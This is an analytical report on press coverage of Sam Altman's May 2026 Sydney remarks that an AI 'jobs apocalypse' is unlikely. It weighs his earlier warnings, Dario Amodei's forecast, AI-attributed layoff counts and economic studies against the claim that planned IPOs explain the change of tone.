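# Media reaction to Sam Altman's May 2026 remarks on AI and jobs, and the claim that share listings explain them

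## Altman's and Amodei's earlier warnings, and what Altman said in Sydney

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, and was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to start the company. Both men have publicly warned that AI will put people out of work. On 26 May 2026 Altman told a banking conference in Sydney that he did not expect a "jobs apocalypse", his and the press's term for sudden mass unemployment caused by AI. He also said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly junior office jobs would disappear.

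At the time, both companies were reportedly preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Before an IPO in the United States, a company files an S-1 with the securities regulator. This registration document includes a list of risks to the business, and the company may first submit a draft confidentially. On the day of the interview, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, discussed the two men's softer words alongside those plans, and other outlets soon made the same point more bluntly. The reading that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings because their companies were preparing IPOs (the IPO-timing interpretation) assumes that Altman had been predicting disaster and that he took it back in Sydney, but both assumptions are only partly true.

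### Altman on jobs before 2025

In 2014, well before ChatGPT existed, Altman warned of "a new idle class" and considered a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, as a remedy. The economics writer Noah Smith cites this in his May 2026 Noahpinion post, *AI's big messaging pivot*, as evidence that Altman used to more or less share the popular belief that AI exists to make most people obsolete.

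By 2023 Altman's message was more mixed. At an event in India that June, Satyan Gajwani of the media company Times Internet asked him whether a country with so many people in rote work should be worried. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman replied that "every technological revolution leads to job change" and that "some jobs will go away". He also said that demand for software was so far ahead of supply that tripling every developer's output would not come close to meeting it. He was blunter in a profile in The Atlantic that summer, saying that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop".

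Altman was still giving the same two-part answer in January 2025. On the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast, Re:Thinking, he said he expected the whole economy to transform eventually and granted that some jobs do vanish. He added that people assume with every new technology that all the jobs are about to go, but "we always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025).

### Amodei's forecast of May 2025

The best-known warning in this story is Amodei's, and people often misstate it. In an interview published by the news site Axios on 28 May 2025, he said that within one to five years AI "could wipe out" half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025).

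That sentence, which uses the word "could", is the reporters' summary of what he told them. In his own quoted words, he described one possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year while "20% of people don't have jobs". The forecast covered half of junior posts in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting. A year later, Rogelberg's article gave it as half of all office jobs, a far larger number. One to five years from late May 2025 means between late May 2026 and late May 2030, and Altman spoke in Sydney two days before that period began.

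Amodei told Axios that AI companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and that he hoped to push both to prepare. He suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, which he said was not in his own economic interest. He said critics reply "You're just hyping it up", and he wanted them to ask themselves what would follow if the people giving the warning were right. Two weeks later, at a technology fair in Paris, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, as Fortune (2025) reported.

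The Axios reporters chose Altman to represent the other side of the argument. They quoted his essay from the previous September, in which a lamplighter from the past marvels at the prosperity of the present. So a year before Sydney, at least some journalists already saw Altman as the optimist of the pair.

### June 2025: the warnings that Fortune had in mind

Rogelberg called the Sydney remarks a reversal of warnings Altman gave in June 2025 that entry-level roles were at serious risk. In the first days of that month, Altman did say that AI could already do work equal to an entry-level employee's, which Fore (2025) reported under the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs*. But this was a claim about what the software can do. It doesn't establish how many junior employees an employer will then do without, and Altman put no figure on that.

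The quotation Rogelberg offered as evidence comes from the Uncapped podcast, hosted by Altman's brother Jack. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD* (Fore, 2025) gives the fuller version. Altman said "a lot of jobs will go away" and many more would "just change dramatically", but people had always been good at "figuring out new things to do". He was "not a believer that that ever runs out". Even Rogelberg's shortened version keeps the hopeful half, so it is an odd choice as proof of an apocalyptic prophecy.

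Later in June, Altman and Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, were asked directly whether they agreed with Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years. They were guests at a live recording of Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast. Barchart, a financial news site, attributes the answer, "No, I don't", to Altman. Lightcap explained that OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had "no evidence" that they were replacing entry-level workers wholesale.

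Altman then said that whole categories of jobs might disappear and that there would be "real pain", arriving faster than in earlier technological changes. But in many more cases, he said, the world would turn out to be short of workers, because demand for code and most other things has no obvious limit, and the new jobs would be better. He thought entry-level workers would be "the people that do the best here" because they were the most fluent with the new tools. The idea that half the jobs would vanish in one, two or five years was, he said, "not how society really works". In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, the podcast's co-host Casey Newton likewise described the exchange as a disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic about near-term job losses.

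This complicates both the idea that Altman reversed his position and his own account. In Sydney he said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that he was "delighted" to have been wrong. Eleven months earlier, however, he had told an audience of about 700 that entry-level workers would fare best. Perhaps he was more pessimistic in private, or perhaps he was thinking of earlier years.

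### July 2025: "totally, totally gone"

The harshest phrase in the sources for this report is Altman's, from 22 July 2025, when he spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. It is less stark in the official record, the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, asked him how AI might affect the labour market. He began by saying that "no one knows what happens next" and that clever-sounding predictions about the economy were worth little. He said that in some cases "entire classes of jobs will go away", and that there would also be "entirely new classes of jobs". He mostly expected history to repeat itself, with better tools letting each person do more.

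Later Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked which areas would suffer. Altman first argued that the economy has far too little labour, citing the hour that a patient spends in a doctor's waiting room. He then said he thought some areas were "just like totally, totally gone", and gave customer support as his only example. Callers used to face a phone tree, several transfers and a long hold, he said, but now an AI answers at once and deals with the problem. He added that it did not bother him at all that no person was on the line.

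Altman then turned to jobs he expected to survive. He said ChatGPT diagnosed illness better than most doctors, but he would not want to entrust his health to it without a human doctor involved. He said programmers had become ten times as productive and might earn three times as much, because the world wanted a hundred or even a thousand times more software. He expected physical work to stay with people until a wave of robots arrived in three to seven years, and he did think society would have to reckon with that.

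Press reports quoted the phrase without most of its context. Cyber Daily's *Altman says AI won’t create a job apocalypse* (2026) presented it as his old position, in contrast to the Sydney remarks. It also garbled a line about people who ring customer support, saying they are "on target and AI" when Altman had said they would be "talking to an AI". His prediction about customer support was strong and unhedged, but it did not extend to office work in general.

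Altman made similar remarks in an August podcast interview, saying that "some classes of jobs will totally go away" and also that a new graduate ought to feel like the luckiest kid in history (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*).

### AI washing and "jobs doomerism", February to May 2026

In early 2026 Altman began to talk about layoffs that companies were already announcing. At the India AI Impact Summit in February he told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 that "there's some AI washing", which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, and also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He did not know the proportions. He added that "We'll find new kinds of jobs, as we do with every tech revolution", but that the effect of AI doing jobs would "begin to be palpable" within the next few years (Rogelberg, 2026). Capacity (2026),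 a trade publication, also reported that he expected real displacement to grow.

Altman cast doubt on AI layoffs while also forecasting more of them. He said that month, more bleakly, that "current jobs are going to get disrupted" and that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that AI runs on. Fortune (2026) took this as Altman "doubling down" on the idea that AI could upend white-collar work.

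Altman returned to both themes on 11 March, at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington. He said almost every company that lays people off blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". But he also said that if workers cannot outwork a GPU, the balance between labour and capital on which capitalism has depended will change, and that he did not think anyone knew what to do about it. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had described himself in December as "not a long-term jobs doomer", but told the summit that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment".

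These remarks are the best evidence for a real change of tone. Altman's emphasis did change in the eleven weeks between "painful adjustment" in March and "delighted to be wrong" in May, but it had already changed before Sydney. Around the start of May he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate" people rather than replace them, and that "jobs doomerism" was "likely long-term wrong", as Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reported. He had also called AI chief executives "tone-deaf" for announcing that their products would take people's jobs. Smith, writing three weeks before the Sydney interview, judged the shift "more evolution than revolution". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* traced the newer message to appearances in India, Japan and South Korea over the preceding months, where Altman had predicted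 heavy churn within industries but no collapse in total employment.

### The Sydney interview

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, held its first Accelerate AI conference on Tuesday 26 May. Matt Comyn, the bank's chief executive, interviewed Altman by video link. Capital Brief, an Australian business publication, put the day's audience at almost 1,000 institutional and business clients, while Comyn (2026), in *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, wrote of 800 people, including technologists and policymakers. The conversation lasted 45 minutes, according to Capital Brief's *Matt Comyn urges Australia to resolve AI copyright standoff*.

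The published accounts cover only a small part of those 45 minutes. Commonwealth Bank posted a write-up with quotations, *We try to think out loud* (2026), and two news agencies covered the event. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) has the fullest version of the remarks on jobs. Morrissey's *Surprisingly dehumanising*, a report for the Australian agency AAP, includes some wording the other accounts don't. AAP puts the "jobs apocalypse" sentence before the admission about entry-level jobs, while Reuters puts it at the very end, so the order in which Altman said these things is uncertain.

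Altman offered a "scorecard" for OpenAI's past predictions, saying the company had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its consequences for society and the economy. Reuters tied this to OpenAI's predictions when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. He was assessing the company's record as well as his own, and social and economic effects in general, including employment.

Altman was more specific about employment, and spoke for himself. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this", he told Comyn. He had expected "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now" than had occurred. He felt that he now understood better why it had not happened, and he was grateful, but "my intuitions were just off". Reuters pointed out that he cited no employment figures. His host was one of several large companies that had announced AI-related job cuts.

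Altman explained his view by describing what happened when he briefly let an AI handle his email, text messages and Slack, the workplace chat service. It replied to people under the label "this is Sam's AI", which he found "surprisingly dehumanising to watch", and he went back to answering some of the messages himself. He concluded that "we really do care about people", and said he could not imagine handing this part of his work, which takes up a huge amount of his time, to an AI "anytime soon". He said the experience had "updated" him, "in both positive and negative ways", towards thinking that AI's effect on jobs would be very different from what OpenAI had expected.

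This is thin support for a claim about the labour market. That people who write to the head of OpenAI want a reply from him doesn't show that anyone cares who reconciles the invoices, and junior office work has a lot more of the second kind of task. At the Federal Reserve ten months earlier, Altman had said much the same about doctors, and had used customer support as an example of where the preference for a human ends. He does seem to have changed his mind about his own messages, because at the Fed he had wished for an AI agent that would "respond to things for me".

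Slow adoption may better explain why junior jobs have survived, though in the bank's account Altman was talking about business in general when he described it. He said the models were "incredibly smart", but on economic adoption "we're still very early". Companies had not yet worked out how to run more efficiently with AI, he said, and he would be more concerned if they were still asking about productivity gains a year later. If slow adoption is the reason, the survival of junior jobs so far is weak evidence about what will happen once adoption catches up. A lasting preference for dealing with people would be much better news for those workers. Altman mentioned both explanations to Comyn, but in the published extracts he did not say how much weight he gave each.

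In the sentence that made the headlines, Altman said "I don't think we're going to have" the sort of jobs apocalypse that some AI companies "advocate or talk about". He named no company, but Anthropic is the obvious candidate, given Amodei's forecast and Altman's public rejection of it. The next day Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) presented the two companies as opposing camps. It quoted Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who had just told a conference at the Vatican of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour "at very large scale". The division was less clear than Axios suggested, because Amodei had by then begun to argue that automation can multiply what workers produce. Still, Altman's remark was at least partly a dig at a competitor, and it let him criticise a kind of talk he had contributed to himself.

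### The charge of fearmongering

Altman knew that he had contributed to it, because he brought up the complaint himself, and the reports record no question that prompted him. He said people tell him he could have spared everyone a lot of gloom and "fear mongering". He defended himself by saying that at the time he had thought, "I see this is a real risk we should probably talk about". He ended with "and it still may", which many retellings left out.

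He did not say who these people were. Critics had made the charge against the industry for at least a year. Amodei was the main target in 2025, when it came from unnamed sceptics he quoted to Axios and, more politely, from Huang. By February 2026 David Stout, the founder of WebAI, was directing it at technology founders as a group. In a commentary for Fortune, which Rogelberg summarised in the article on AI washing, Stout argued that founders under pressure to justify enormous spending on AI had created narratives of mass displacement.

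In April, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Altman asked the public to tone down the debate about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* called the violence terrifying and morally wrong, then asked who had made the debate so heated in the first place. Altman in effect answered that question in Sydney six weeks later. Newton, who writes Platformer, discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

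The answer fits with his other remarks to Comyn. He said OpenAI tries "to think out loud", and that because AI will affect so much of society, he would rather err towards "too much transparency and occasionally being wrong". On this account, being candid means sometimes giving warnings that do not come true. That position is reasonable but also convenient, since Altman can use it to excuse both the alarm and the reassurance.

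### What he took back and what he left open

Altman's retraction covers only the pace of job losses up to May 2026. He said that he had misjudged how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated "by now". The bank's write-up similarly describes his error as one about AI's "short-term impact", and in AAP's account the issue of jobs had played out differently than expected "so far".

Altman also made a forecast. He said "I don't think we're going to have" an apocalypse, which is more reassuring than the "painful adjustment" of March. But a person can reject an apocalypse and still expect whole occupations to disappear, as Altman had since at least 2023. He also left open the possibility of an apocalypse with the words "It still may."

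Some reports said he had retracted more than this. Axios wrote that he admitted being wrong about projections that AI would wipe out entire categories of jobs. The remarks quoted by the bank, Reuters and AAP do not include that admission. They do not mention customer support, the one category he had called "totally, totally gone", and they do not retract his February prediction that the effect on jobs would become palpable within a few years. He also warned the bank's clients against the "psychologically convenient" option of pretending the changes were all a long way off.

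## First news reports and the contrast with layoffs

Most outlets that covered the Sydney interview relied on one Reuters story, by Scott Murdoch. Gizmodo, PYMNTS, The Next Web and TheStreet all credited it, and the insurance trade publication Claims Journal was still carrying it two days later. The accounts therefore use much the same quotations and differ mainly in the context they added, most commonly layoffs.

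### The Reuters story and the reports that followed it

Reuters reported in its headline that Altman called a jobs apocalypse "unlikely", but its first sentence more firmly reported him saying that AI "would not" lead to a global one. His quoted words, "I don't think we're going to have", are closer to the headline, and the word "global" appears in none of the quotations. Benzinga used the firmer version in its headline, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Not Lead To A Global 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), and PYMNTS went further with *OpenAI's Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*. All three articles also quoted his remark that the risk was real "and it still may", so people who read to the end saw more of his caution than people who read only the headline.

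Reuters' own evidence on the other side was a single sentence saying that HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Commonwealth Bank had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs. Murdoch gave no numbers for any of the four and did not say how many of the jobs were junior, the kind Altman had been talking about.

Benzinga, a stock-market news site, listed 8,000 layoffs at Meta, 5,000 at Salesforce, where AI agents had taken over customer service conversations, and an estimated 20,000 to 30,000 at Oracle. It presented all three companies as citing AI for mass layoffs, although it described Oracle as moving money into AI infrastructure.

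In TIME, Schneid (2026) instead contrasted Altman's older statements with his new ones in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*. She then brought in the planned share sales, as Fortune (2026) did the same day. But much of her article is about companies that were struggling to make AI pay. Uber's technology chief had admitted that the company used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. Schneid's summary of the interview includes "my intuitions were just off" and the "human part" of work but leaves out "it still may", which Reuters included between them.

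The costs in TIME's article suggest that AI was often too expensive to replace junior staff. That fits Altman's remark that adoption was still very early. It fits badly with the layoffs in Benzinga's list, because if AI costs more than the people it would replace, few of them lost their jobs because AI was cheaper. A critic who cites both the costs and the layoffs would need to explain the discrepancy.

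eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' Predictions* (2026) mentioned AI-related workforce cuts only in general terms, with no company and no figure, and it dropped "it still may". Even so, it understood him better than some of the outlets that kept the words. It took his remarks to be about the pace of displacement, and called them a more cautious reading of how fast disruption might come rather than a dismissal of workers' concerns.

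The Next Web took nearly the same view, describing a "calibration of the timing and shape" of the disruption. Its report was the most favourable of the early ones and said the data so far were consistent with Altman's view. It also said he had conceded that customer support will largely disappear. He had said so on other occasions, but the remarks Reuters quoted from Sydney do not include this concession.

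The harshest piece was Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like the Record to Show AI Will Not Take Your Job*. It contrasted Altman's remarks with his own past, starting with a line from 2015, "My job is to help people destroy jobs". It kept Altman's hedge but printed it as "it still may [be]", which makes clear that he meant the risk was still real. Gizmodo agreed with Altman that companies had used AI as an excuse for layoffs. Its better argument, which the layoff figures can't prove or disprove, was that OpenAI will go on selling its technology to companies that want to replace workers with it, whatever Altman now forecasts.

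A week and a half after the interview, new figures strengthened the contrast. The Miami Herald's *AI jobs apocalypse reaches a new high*, a story from the financial site TheStreet, argued that Altman's original predictions were starting to come true just as he gave them up. It ended with his full quotation, including "it still may".

### What the layoff counts measure

TheStreet's figures came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

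*AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026), published by Fox Business, reported that US employers announced 97,006 job cuts in May 2026. For the third month in a row, AI was the leading reason. Employers blamed it for 38,579 of the cuts, the most in any month since the count began. That was 40% of May's cuts, up from 7% in January. Employers blamed AI for 87,714 cuts in the first five months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025.

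Technology companies announced 123,653 cuts between January and May, 66% more than in the same months of 2025. Burleigh (2026), in Fortune, put the industry's total for all of 2025 at 155,000, so the first five months of 2026 brought about four-fifths as many cuts as the whole previous year. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech, gave a lower count of just over 115,000 technology layoffs for the same five months. It also reported "nearly 50,000" cuts blamed on AI, but that figure matches Challenger's total only to the end of April and so leaves out May, the record month.

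The best-known case was Meta, which laid off nearly 8,000 people. Axios also named Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify as companies that had tied restructurings to what AI could do. In April, Snap had announced layoffs of about 1,000 people, 16% of its staff, and cited AI, Rogelberg reported.

These numbers are based on the reasons employers give, and "because of AI" can mean different things. At Salesforce it seems to mean that software now does work people used to do. Even such layoffs can be premature. According to Wallstreetcn, about half of the companies that had cut customer service staff citing AI were planning to hire people again, because the automated service was not good enough.

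Meta and Oracle seem to have cut jobs partly to pay for AI, which is not necessarily doing the work of the people laid off. Meta's layoffs came after it projected at least $125 billion of capital spending on AI for the year. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that "AI costs a lot of money" and that layoffs can offset some of it. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), a running list of such cuts, makes the same point about Oracle, which was building data centres while its June filing showed 21,000 fewer employees than a year before. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, also described the layoffs as moving budgets from pay to computing.

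The savings are small next to the spending, though. Suppose each of Meta's 8,000 employees cost the company $500,000 a year, which is a high guess. Laying them all off would save $4 billion, or about 3% of the $125 billion. Paying for AI may be part of the motive for the layoffs, but it can hardly be all of it.

In other cases, companies blame AI for layoffs that have another cause, a practice called AI washing. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, told Fortune that companies were using AI to explain away thin margins caused by cautious consumers and geopolitical tension. Nobody has a reliable way to divide Challenger's total among these causes. Employers may not know the proportions themselves, and they have reasons to prefer the explanation that makes them look modern.

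### The count after May

May turned out to be a peak. By October, AI had almost vanished from employers' stated reasons, and in November it came back.

| 2026 | Cuts announced | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | about 83,000 | about 22,000 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | under 1,320 | under 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The totals for the last two months are from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI figures are from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. CFi.CN gives 142,393 cuts blamed on AI from January to November. Subtracting the earlier totals leaves about 33,700 for the five months from June to October, fewer than in May alone.

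A few large announcements can dominate the count, which would explain a sixteenfold jump from one month to the next better than a technology gradually taking over tasks would. Some of these announcements also describe plans that are years away. CFi.CN mentions that Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20–30% by 2030.

Over the year as a whole, cuts blamed on AI rose by 160% while all announced cuts fell by 41%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which reprinted a story from The Hill. AI may have been displacing more people while the rest of the economy calmed down, or employers may have started to blame AI for cuts they would have attributed to restructuring a year earlier. In October, the headline of Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) added that the labour data "isn't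 buying it".

Andy Challenger noted that the companies citing AI in November had come to include insurers and makers of consumer products, and that they were tying it to long-term plans for how the work gets done. This change is harder to attribute to fashion in the technology industry.

### The economy-wide data

The study that Altman's defenders cited most came from Gimbel and her colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale. They published the first version in October 2025 and shared the findings in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix of jobs Americans hold should be shifting unusually fast away from those most exposed to AI. A job is exposed if a tool like ChatGPT could considerably speed up a large share of its tasks.

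The Yale Budget Lab measured the shift with a dissimilarity index, as Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* describes. The index is half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of all workers between two dates, ignoring whether each change is a rise or a fall. If 1% of all workers moved from bookkeeping to nursing and nothing else changed, the index would be one percentage point.

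In the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the mix of jobs changed only slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, and the faster change had begun before the launch. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed about the same, and the unemployed were not increasingly coming from exposed jobs. An update through March 2026, the latest available when Altman spoke, found the same. Gimbel told Fortune that "it just doesn't seem like there's major macroeconomic effects here".

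The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that between 2022 and early 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the fifth least exposed. In a survey that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, nearly 90% of executives across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia said AI had had no effect on employment at their companies in the previous three years.

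None of this conflicts with the layoff counts, mainly because of scale. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The 142,393 cuts that employers blamed on AI in eleven months come to less than one in a thousand of those, even if every cut was genuine and nobody found other work, and many people will have found it. Layoff counts also leave out hiring. Technology companies announced both the most cuts and the most hiring of any industry in May, and software engineering vacancies on the jobs site Indeed were up 18% on the year while vacancies in general fell.

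The Yale method also misses one kind of layoff. If a company cuts every department by a tenth to pay for chips, its mix of occupations doesn't change. Gimbel and her colleagues acknowledged that the method is coarse, and compared it to one that would notice a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove. In this case, the small effect it might miss would be among young people.

### Young workers and the timing problem

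The strongest evidence against Altman's optimism is a study of payroll records from ADP by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors. They found that since ChatGPT appeared, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen relative to that of other workers. Rogelberg gives the drop as 13%, and later researchers cite about 16%. Employment held steady or grew for most of the experienced workers in the same occupations. The young workers in the study are close to the entry-level office workers Altman was discussing in Sydney, but Reuters, Benzinga and eWeek did not mention the finding.

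It is hard to show that AI was the cause. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, checked the timing with monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each of 22 broad occupational groups in each state, they estimated the chance that a worker was claiming benefits. They then compared this with the group's exposure to AI, which ranges from about 7% of tasks in construction to 74% in computing and mathematics.

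Workers exposed to AI normally have an unemployment risk 20–80% below that of unexposed workers. The gap widened in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. It began to close in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Exposed workers' risk levelled off after the launch, whereas it should have kept rising as more employers adopted AI if AI were the cause.

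Frank and colleagues suspect interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising eight months before ChatGPT's launch. The launch appears to have had a large effect when their statistical model leaves out interest rates, but it explains almost nothing further when the model allows exposed occupations to respond to rates in their own way. The study covers only one episode of steep increases, so it does not prove that interest rates caused the harm, but it does show how easily a before-and-after comparison around November 2022 can mislead.

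New graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance, so the researchers studied them using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards went into jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills that AI affects found work faster than others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI had made those skills worthless.

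California, Washington and Alaska are exceptions. Unemployment risk in computing and mathematical jobs rose there after ChatGPT's launch, and the researchers say timing alone cannot rule out AI as a cause in those states. Many of the companies whose layoffs make the news are based in California and Washington, so a reporter who covers Silicon Valley and an economist with national data could both be describing what they see accurately.

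A bigger limitation is that the unemployment records stop in October 2025. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task an AI model can complete has been doubling about every three months since 2024. At that pace, it would have doubled twice between October 2025 and Altman's remarks in Sydney, and more than four times by December 2026. Their study is good evidence that AI did not cause the slump people had blamed on it, but much weaker evidence about the AI that companies are buying now.

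### Companies that spend heavily on AI

Another way to look for the effect is to follow the companies that use AI most. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 30 June 2026) matched the payments of 21,559 US firms to records of whom those firms employed. The payment data came from Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, and the employment records came from Revelio Labs, which compiles them from online professional profiles. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp. The third, Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, also co-wrote the study with Frank.

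The researchers counted a firm as having adopted AI once it had spent at least $100 a month on it for three months in a row. They split the adopters by monthly AI spending per employee, which averaged about $34 in the top third and under $3 in the rest. Because firms that adopt AI tend to be growing quickly anyway, they compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later would.

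Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders employed 10.2% more people than the comparison firms, and 12% more in entry-level posts. Light spenders showed no significant change. Even customer service staff increased by about 6% at the heavy spenders. The entry-level increase is the finding most favorable to Altman in any of the studies, because it occurred at the firms where AI would be expected to eliminate such jobs.

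But the result rests on far fewer than the 21,559 firms in the study. Almost 16,000 never adopted AI under the researchers' definition, and only 1,664 were heavy spenders. The heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees, about ten of them entry-level. For a firm of that size, the estimated gain is roughly three extra people, one of them junior. Nearly two-thirds of the heavy spenders were in technology, finance or professional services, and the gains were concentrated in information businesses.

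AI also may not have caused the growth. A start-up that has just raised money will probably hire people and buy AI subscriptions at about the same time. The comparison with later adopters should reduce this problem, but the heavy spenders' total employment was already diverging from the comparison firms' in three of the eleven months checked before adoption. The study makes it hard to argue that using a lot of AI always means employing fewer people, but it has little bearing on companies with tens of thousands of employees, such as Meta and Oracle.

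An earlier paper by Stevens, *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), used Ramp's payment data and found that some firms had directly replaced freelancers with AI. Firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT appeared, and spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut. Stevens warned that this was a pattern within firms and did not imply a loss of jobs overall. The freelancers still lost work, but layoff counts would miss this because a company doesn't have to announce that it has stopped hiring someone by the hour.

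### Did the layoffs contradict Altman?

The layoffs did not contradict Altman's claim that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs by May 2026 than he had expected. He has never published the number he expected, so no count could strictly prove him wrong. If he had in mind anything like Amodei's forecast of half of such jobs, the 87,714 announced cuts were far fewer, even though they included jobs at every level of seniority and AI was only the stated reason for them. The layoffs would have refuted a claim that AI was eliminating no jobs, but Altman did not make that claim, and he had said in February that some displacement was real.

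The economy-wide studies show that no jobs apocalypse had happened by early 2026, but they don't establish Altman's forecast that none will. Unemployment was still only 4.1% in October, but AI-related cuts spread to insurers and consumer goods companies in November, as one would expect early on if he were wrong. The same spread would also appear if AI had become an accepted explanation for layoffs. In June, Andy Challenger said that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted" and that the open question was how fast it would change the workforce. That is close to Altman's position when his caveat, "it still may", is included.

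The reports that contrasted Altman's remarks with layoffs were right that he had offered an anecdote about his inbox and no figures, while thousands of people had just lost jobs at companies that cited AI as the reason. But most of the reports did not put the 8,000 jobs cut at Meta in proportion to the national labour market. They also paid too little attention to hiring. Employers that want fewer junior staff can recruit fewer of them, which layoff counts do not capture.

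### Call centres

Call centres, the one line of work that Altman had described as "totally, totally gone", show how this can happen. Nine days before the Sydney interview, Fortune (2026) presented call centre work as a job that had survived. As an explanation, it explored the Jevons paradox, the observation that making a resource cheaper to use can increase its total use. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested that AI was making it easier to trade labour between countries by lowering the language barrier. A later version by Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, described overseas call centre employment in its headline as "still skyrocketing".

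In the United States, however, the number of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, or by just under 4%, according to government statistics quoted in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine dates the start of the decline to 2024, when AI was becoming more widespread, but work moving abroad would also lower the number. Between 30% and 45% of contact centre staff leave every year, so employers could have cut that many jobs without laying anyone off. The magazine still expected them to need more than 750,000 replacements a year.

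## Fortune's article and how its IPO point spread

Rogelberg's Fortune article of 26 May also mentions call centre work. She cites Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, who counts it among the jobs that have held steady or grown even though AI can do much of the work. But other outlets mostly picked up her headline, in which Altman and Amodei are walking back their predictions "as they eye blockbuster IPOs".

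### What Rogelberg asserted and what she implied

The "as" in the headline can mean "while" or "because", and Rogelberg gives evidence only for "while". After the headline, she mentions the IPOs in just one sentence, writing that both companies were "reportedly preparing" to list during the year, each with an estimated valuation of $1 trillion. She quotes nobody who connects those plans to the change of tone, and she doesn't argue for a connection herself. The sentence comes directly after Altman's answer to the charge of fearmongering, where a reader is probably already wondering about his motives. Still, someone who skipped the headline could finish the article without suspecting that the IPOs explained the change of tone. Editors often write headlines, so the suggestion may not have been hers.

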